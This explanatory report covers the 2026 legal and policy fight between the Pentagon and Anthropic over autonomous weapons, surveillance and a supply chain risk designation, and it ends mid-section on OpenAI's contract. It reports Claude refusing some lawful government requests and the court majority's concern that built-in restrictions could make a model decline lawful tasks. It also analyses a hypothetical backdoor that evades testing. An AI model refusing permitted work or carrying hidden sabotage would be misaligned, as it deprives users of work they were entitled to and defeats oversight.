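Michael's case for autonomous weapons is strongest for defence against objects. He argued on the podcast that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at in space, and that an automatic response there carries little risk. He also asked who could oppose a laser that automatically shoots down drones approaching a base full of sleeping soldiers. Few people would oppose it, and Anthropic says its terms allowed missile defence "and similar uses". A swarm that hunts people on the ground is harder to justify because an error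 could kill civilians. Michael wants armed machines in general to have more autonomy because rivals such as China could build autonomous weapons too. He says the military is developing procedures that vary the degree of autonomy with the risk.

The Pentagon already had a policy on such weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and the Arms Control Association notes that it leaves "appropriate levels" undefined. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when it came out, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

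The directive mainly requires testing and approval. Developers must show in realistic trials that a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three at the first stage.

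Some systems are exempt from this senior review. They include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the targets are objects. The laser in Michael's example would probably qualify if an operator supervised it. The Pentagon's policy is therefore a general rule with written exceptions for urgent defence, which is the approach Michael said would not work in a contract. He could reply that the Pentagon can amend its directive whenever it likes but would need Anthropic's consent to amend a contract.

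The Pentagon can also argue that it is better able than Anthropic to judge a weapon. It tests every Claude model before use, and it knows the sensors, the explosives and the battlefield. But Anthropic knows how the model was trained and where it tends to fail, and someone deciding whether to field the weapon would want both kinds of knowledge.

If the Pentagon followed its directive strictly, an unreliable weapon would fail the tests, and Anthropic's ban would make little difference. The ban matters if officials weaken or waive the tests. Hegseth made this more likely when he instructed officials to waive non-statutory requirements that slow the adoption of AI, although he did not mention the directive by name. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove a safeguard against inadequate testing while also promising to move faster.

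The directive may also not cover some uses of a model like Claude. It applies to weapon systems, and a program that sorts intelligence and recommends targets is not obviously one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. About a week later, Michael said on the podcast that he needed a partner for autonomy "because someday it'll be real", which is hard to reconcile with Parnell's statement. In autumn 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memorandum set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

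### Purchased data and mass surveillance

Anthropic's other refusal concerns information that the government can often get without a warrant. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the two civil liberties groups filed in support of Anthropic in a related case, describes the trade in this information. Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read. Commercial brokers buy these records, combine them and sell them to customers including government agencies.

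The groups give several military examples. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. Special Operations Command bought a tool called Locate X, whose users can draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Another broker sold military customers data from a Muslim prayer app and a dating app. The NSA and other Pentagon agencies have bought records that can show which websites Americans visit.

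Such records often come without names, but an analyst can easily add them. Suppose a phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one hospital. Property records would give the owner of the house, and the hospital's website might list the same person as a nurse. The analyst could then add the nurse's browsing, social media posts, visits to a church and attendance at a protest. The agency might have acquired each of these records lawfully, and most of them would reveal little on their own.

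Until recently, the labour needed to profile people protected most of them. If an analyst needed a day to build one profile, profiling all of America's roughly 260 million adults would take about a million analysts working for a year. No agency could afford that, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A capable model might build each profile in seconds. This is the main reason Amodei claims the law has not caught up. He told Michael in their emails that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

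The two groups identify several gaps in the law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government may demand from phone and internet companies, but not what it may buy from data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a suspect's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that decision too narrow to cover data anyone can buy. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including information for sale, if they reasonably believe a departmental function requires it.

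Officials have also interpreted the law broadly in secret. For nearly a decade the NSA collected records of almost every American phone call under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation, arguing that a small fraction of the records might be useful. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013. People who suspect that an agency is watching them also struggle to challenge the surveillance in court, because the government can argue that they have no proof of it.

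The groups are advocates, and their evidence does not show that the Pentagon has used Claude to profile the population. They also point out that Anthropic reportedly did not object to the use of its models on communications collected under foreign intelligence law, which include those of many Americans. It is therefore unclear exactly what Anthropic means by mass surveillance. Amodei's argument to Michael was also partly technical. He warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

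The Pentagon replied that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and that the law already controlled what it could do. Parnell described "all lawful purposes" as a "simple, common-sense request". But the law resolves Anthropic's concern only if it prohibits the surveillance Anthropic is worried about, and in that case repeating the prohibition in a contract would restrict the Pentagon very little. Michael's complaint that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system suggests that the law allows some of this surveillance.

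The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to a vague ban on mass surveillance. Foreign intelligence databases inevitably contain information about some Americans, and a supplier that disliked an operation could call it mass surveillance and threaten to withdraw. A narrower clause would have reduced this risk, for example by barring the Pentagon from using Claude to build a profile of an American from purchased data unless a court had approved an investigation of that person. Analysts could then have continued their work on foreign targets, and a judge rather than Anthropic would have settled doubtful cases.

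### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government does not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or compromised. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it.

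He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

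Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. In principle, both could be true. A country can depend on gas from a hostile neighbour, and that dependence makes the neighbour dangerous. Michael's worry that a supplier might withdraw in the middle of a war was about this kind of dependence.

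But Hegseth's threats to compel Anthropic to produce a new version of its models for the military and to blacklist it as a security risk were inconsistent. If he had believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models, forcing its resentful engineers to build the new version would have been reckless. Compulsion made some sense if he thought the company was honest but stubborn, but in that case blacklisting it did not. The threats are easier to explain as bargaining, since Anthropic stood to lose heavily either way.

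It was also doubtful whether the Defense Production Act could be used this way, and experts disagreed. President Biden had invoked the law in 2023 to make AI companies share safety information. Forcing a company to make a product it had refused to make would go much further, and Nolan compares it to nationalisation. Albergotti expected the Pentagon to use the Act and thought Anthropic might welcome it as a way to comply without giving in. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, suggested the Pentagon simply cancel the contract.

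The Pentagon sent what it called its "best and final" offer on the night of 25 February. Anthropic said the new wording made "virtually no progress" and that its safeguards came with legal language that would let the Pentagon ignore them at will. The next day Amodei publicly refused the offer, but said he would keep Claude available on Anthropic's terms for as long as the military needed it, to avoid disrupting operations.

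At 3:47 that Friday afternoon, Trump announced that all federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, but he did not use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic then challenged the designation in court.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

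During these negotiations, a framework that the Biden administration had published with its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI also limited the government's use of AI. Among other prohibitions, it barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, and from removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It did not ban autonomous weapons in general or the purchase of data about Americans, so it was no substitute for Anthropic's two restrictions.

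The framework no longer applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework. Some of its protections survive elsewhere. The Constitution still protects free speech, and a senior defence official said in February that the Pentagon would keep a human involved in every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons.

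Trump's memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and the use of AI to censor free speech. The ban on unlawful surveillance does not affect the use of purchased data, since the dispute was about surveillance that is lawful. The American privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

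The memorandum also extended the Pentagon's view of suppliers across the national security system, including the intelligence agencies. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or weaken an AI system their staff depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

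Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how he would reduce the risks if he shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

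A House version of the bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. In mid-2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate proposals' path through Congress as uncertain. Unless Congress puts such limits into law, the Pentagon can relax its rules on autonomous weapons without changing its contracts.

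## Anthropic as a supply chain risk: the Pentagon's case and the courts

The Pentagon had not yet set out its reasons when Hegseth announced on 27 February that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with the company, supplied them in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memorandum contains the government's entire rationale. The only earlier document the government offered in support, a vendor's preliminary report of 26 February, contains no evidence of the risks Michael described.

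The memorandum describes a worst case in which a supplier disables or alters a model while soldiers depend on it. Hegseth had invoked two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions within a month of each other.

### Michael's claims and the court record

Michael reasonably assumed that nobody can fully inspect how an AI model reaches its answers. He concluded that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, which might have hidden biases or backdoors in it.

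A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that lets an outsider control it or read its data. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" in the middle of a war if it felt the military had crossed a red line, but he did not explain how. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government produced no evidence that it can. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", though it had been the main fear in the memorandum.

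Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A Claude model on a military network is fixed, unlike some software that keeps learning while people use it. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Before each installation, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

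The remaining possibility was that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a new version. This is the most serious part of the technical case, because testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts a model will receive. If a saboteur trained a model to misbehave on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random test prompts would miss the flaw 99% of the time. But the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate. It had audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any. A worried official could keep the version that had already passed and refuse the next one.

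The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If the aim of worst-case planning is to avoid a poisoned model, replacing Claude with a competitor's model leaves the same disaster possible. Michael could justify singling out Anthropic only by arguing that it was more likely than its competitors to poison a model, and that claim about probability needs some evidence about the company.

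He offered three kinds of evidence. First, he claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He was referring to a December meeting where, he said, its leaders proposed that the military call the company to request exceptions. If his account is right, the phrase has some basis, because an officer would need Anthropic's approval for an exception. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

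Michael also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. This was apparently the inquiry to Palantir after the Maduro raid. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

Finally, he accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for publicity and of behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Amodei had published a long essay on AI risks in January and given an interview to the New York Times on 12 February. Yet on 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile party, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It's hard to believe he expected sabotage from a company he was close to signing a contract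 with.

### Two laws with different definitions

Congress passed the law now known as section 3252 of Title 10 because it feared that foreign suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. In 2018 it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which includes section 4713 of Title 41. Section 4713 gives similar powers to agencies across the government, but its differences from section 3252 turned out to be important. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the newer law's definition of supply chain risk.

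| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Feared result | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading the system | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating the product |
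| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, except in an urgent case |
| Court | Ordinary federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Under both laws, the official must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". An agency may therefore prepare for a very bad outcome, but it must also consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

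Anthropic received letters about the decision on 4 March. According to its D.C. Circuit brief (Anthropic, 2026), it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Five months later she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The ruling covered Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's announcement of 27 February and the formal designation under section 3252.

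Lin held that the designation did not fit the statute. Section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hidden code, but Anthropic had openly stated which contract terms it would not accept. Michael had argued that Anthropic's own terms gave it an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition. Lin thought that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly, and that if it did, the Secretary could designate any company he found difficult.

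Another reason to doubt that open refusal points to sabotage is that a company secretly planning to corrupt its model would do better to accept every term, stay friendly and keep its contract. By refusing openly, Anthropic became an inconvenient supplier, but it also warned the Pentagon exactly where to expect disagreement.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to prevent hasty decisions. Its rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, whose job was research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was bargaining with Anthropic. The rule had not changed, although he said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees declaring that no milder measure would work, but they did not include the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires.

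An obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and accept Amodei's offer to help with the transition. The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of products supplied by other contractors. This was a real difficulty because the Pentagon got much of its access to Claude through such companies, but Michael had not mentioned it in the memorandum. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules appear to provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

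Hegseth's announcement went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, barring every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a company selling boots to the Army could not use Claude even in its civilian business. The government conceded that no statute gave him this power. In its report on a hearing before Lin, Lawfare wrote that a government lawyer said the ban was no longer part of the case. But Hegseth never formally withdrew it, and Lin ruled it unlawful.

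Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". In such cases the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence first and let the company answer. It can skip that step in an emergency, but Lin saw none here. A short conversation could have corrected Michael's mistake about access to deployed models.

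She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had taken no final action. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude and choose another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

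### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

In the section 4713 case, all three judges on the panel declined on 8 April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while they considered the case, in an order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

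At the hearing on 19 May, two of the judges repeatedly raised the nature of the technology. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," said Gregory Katsas, and Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no sign of malice. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

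Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude beforehand, so his reasoning did not depend on the discredited theory that the company could reach into a military network. Anthropic trains the model to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of broader principles. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, had told the court that this training makes Claude respect values such as privacy and political freedom.

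The majority noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". It was presumably referring in part to 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority added that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

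This argument is much better than the one about backdoors. A model trained to protect privacy might refuse a lawful intelligence task even if the contract allows it, without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Testing would reveal many of these refusals, but probably not all.

But the argument applies to other suppliers too. Every major American developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and agreeing to "all lawful uses" does not remove that training. Lin had noticed a related problem with the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger. The majority could answer that a supplier's refusal to sign makes later trouble more likely. That is plausible for disputes and refusals, but much less so for sabotage.

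The legal question was whether built-in restrictions and contractual limits count as "manipulating" a product. Anthropic argued that the statute targets people with hostile intentions. The majority used dictionary definitions to read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, motive is irrelevant. The risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

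The text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713 where the older law has "an adversary". It also applied the word "maliciously" only to introducing unwanted functions, which suggests that the other acts on the list might not require malice. A military planner would also care little about motive, because a model that fails in battle does the same damage whatever its maker intended.

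The majority also deferred to the Pentagon on the facts, saying that "assessments of national security" call for "more deference". The judges looked for enough support in the record for excluding Claude and found it "ample", without deciding whether they would have excluded Claude themselves. Lin had also accepted that security officials deserve deference, but she held that even maximum deference could not help them when they had no concrete reason to suspect sabotage.

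The majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when an urgent security interest requires immediate action. The urgency is debatable, since Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could reply that an army at war needs time to replace even a tool it distrusts.

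### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. She read the disputed words in light of the surrounding text and the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She argued that "manipulate" should mean something similar to sabotage, which begins the list in which it appears. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in a database of civil rights lawsuits, says she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition. This is evidently a mistake, because that was the majority's position.

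Her main worry was how far the majority's definition reaches. If any control over a product counts as manipulation, then once the Pentagon considers a contractor's licence terms unreasonable, a contractor able and willing to enforce them poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. Many ordinary products would seem to qualify. A drone maker might program its aircraft not to fly near airports, or a software company might disable a program when the licence expires. Officials would probably never use section 4713 against most such companies, but the companies would have to rely on officials' restraint.

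In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) supports her view of the statute's purpose, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements describe different threats. Legislative history is weaker evidence than the words of a law, since Congress votes only on the words. But "manipulate" is ambiguous enough here that the history seems worth consulting.

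The vote did not follow party lines neatly. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

### Did the Pentagon punish speech or a refusal to sign?

On the First Amendment, Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion seriously harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the two. He noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract in July 2025 even though the company had called for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when the company rejected the contract term.

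Lin interpreted the same weeks differently, finding no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the newspapers. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on social media a day after Amodei's public statement, before anyone had completed the required paperwork. Michael himself had listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement on 26 February. Separating them would require knowing what the Pentagon would have done to a company that refused silently, or to one that signed but kept complaining.

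Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February is the best evidence for the majority. He threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement, and he made it depend on the contract term. So Anthropic might well have lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain even if it had refused the term without saying so publicly. But a contract dispute does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why military contractors could not deal with Anthropic in their civilian business, and those measures look much more like punishment.

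The rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's commercial ban. The government may have acted lawfully in the narrow measure and unlawfully in the broad ones. But the courts still disagree about motive, since Lin thought the formal designation was retaliation too.

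### Effects on procurement and contractors

In the first week of March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by about the start of September. The order also applied to contracts throughout the defence industry. Lin dates it to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March.

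Civilian agencies reacted to Trump's announcement within days. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, the Treasury removed Anthropic's models, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders. None of these agencies had found a fault in Claude. Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped them from enforcing Trump's order, but the exclusion under section 4713 remained in force.

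The Pentagon seems not to have thought through the practical problem for contractors, who might sell a product that included Claude or employ a programmer who had used it to write a few lines of code years earlier. Technology trade associations told Lin about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance". Some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep selling to the Pentagon. TechNet (2026) and three other associations also backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

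The Justice Department later interpreted the section 3252 designation narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. The department said the Pentagon could forbid this too, but would have to do so separately.

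These concessions undermine the security argument. If Anthropic might poison its models, code that Claude writes for military systems is an obvious risk, yet the designation did not prevent Claude from writing such code. And if the Pentagon can tell contractors not to use Claude, it already had a less intrusive option.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. The government pointed out that Anthropic kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, because by then her injunction had suspended most of the measures.

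It is less clear how quickly the Pentagon itself stopped using Claude. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers argued before Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. According to a September 2026 statement, 90% of classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, though that could refer to users, tasks or spending. If the figure is roughly right, the Pentagon took about half a year to replace most of its use of a tool it had feared losing, which suggests that a planned transition would have been feasible without the designation.

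Meanwhile, the government was discussing joint work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy it. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

### Who supported each side

Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic, and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former civilian heads of the armed services, retired senior officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, libertarian groups and employees of rival AI companies. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, also supported Anthropic, filing jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology.

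Joel Thayer filed the brief for the Pentagon's side. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded.

The imbalance in briefs is weak evidence about the law, and it evidently did not sway the majority. People also file such briefs when they feel threatened, and technology companies had more to fear from this precedent than the Pentagon had to gain. The support for Anthropic from former officers and officials is more interesting, because many of them have been responsible for military readiness. It shows at least that people with this experience do not all regard a supplier's limits as a security threat.

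### The commander's problem and the supplier's warning

The best argument for the Pentagon concerns planning. Suppose Claude can do the work of 20 intelligence analysts. A commander who trusts it completely can send those analysts elsewhere. But if she thinks it might refuse a task at a critical moment, or that its maker might start a dispute, she has to keep the 20 in reserve and loses most of the benefit. Even a small doubt can have this effect, so it's reasonable for her to prefer a supplier who causes none.

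This is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk, because the Pentagon could solve the commander's problem equally well by buying another model and telling its contractors to do the same. Her problem also depends on the refusal being unexpected. Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in place for two years, and a clear, stable limit is easier to plan around than an unexplained refusal from a model with no stated limits. The proposed phone call would have been the worst arrangement for her, because she could not have known the answer beforehand.

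Anthropic's best argument is that the threat of losing defence revenue could discourage suppliers from raising problems with their models. The company that trained a model usually knows most about where it fails, and the Pentagon needs to hear about those failures before it relies on the model in combat. A supplier with $1 billion in defence revenue might have doubts about using its model to select targets. If it thinks insisting on a limit carries a 5% risk of losing all that revenue, the expected cost is $50 million, while the benefit would go mainly to soldiers and civilians who might otherwise be hit by mistake. Some companies would speak up anyway, but a policy should not depend on companies acting against their financial interest.

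The majority would presumably answer that Anthropic remained free to warn and lost its place only because it insisted on a binding term. A company can still attach advice to its product, as Google did when it wrote that its models "should not" be used in certain ways. But after Michael counted statements to the press as evidence of a security risk, a supplier can't be sure that officials will respect the distinction between advice and a binding term. Advice is also easier to ignore than a contractual limit, especially for officials under orders to move fast.

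On balance, the Pentagon had good reason to look for another supplier, but not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The sabotage scenario depended on access that Anthropic did not have, and the fear of unexpected refusals also applies to the replacements. The label's main added effect was to warn other companies. It is less clear whether section 4713 permits the exclusion anyway, because Congress worded it broadly.

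### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also says that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the panel's decision conflicts with Supreme Court rulings, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's decision. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

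Full-court rehearings are rare, but Samuel Morse thinks Anthropic will probably get one. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) points out that in three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to do this, but estimating Anthropic's chances would also require knowing how often it refuses. Anthropic's case was still open in mid-November.

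The government has separately appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic's speech, and the September ruling stands, two appeals courts will have given different accounts of the events of the same week in February. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such disagreements.

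## OpenAI's classified contract and the objections of AI workers

Hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed on 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI's safety principles included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force", and that the Pentagon had put them into the agreement, according to The Intercept (2026). These sounded like the limits the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders must judge from a few paragraphs whether OpenAI got the same limits or weaker ones.

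### The three red lines and the contract's wording

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Anthropic had insisted only on limits like the first two.

The contract begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Most of the restrictions that follow refer back to existing rules. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot, so this clause forbids little that the Pentagon's rules allow. Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions stops the model from taking over a decision only if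 an existing rule reserves it for a human.

The original terms on surveillance required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with several statutes and directives. They also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The word "unconstrained" weakens the ban, because an official could argue that any internal rule counts as a constraint.

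### Filters, cloud servers and cleared staff

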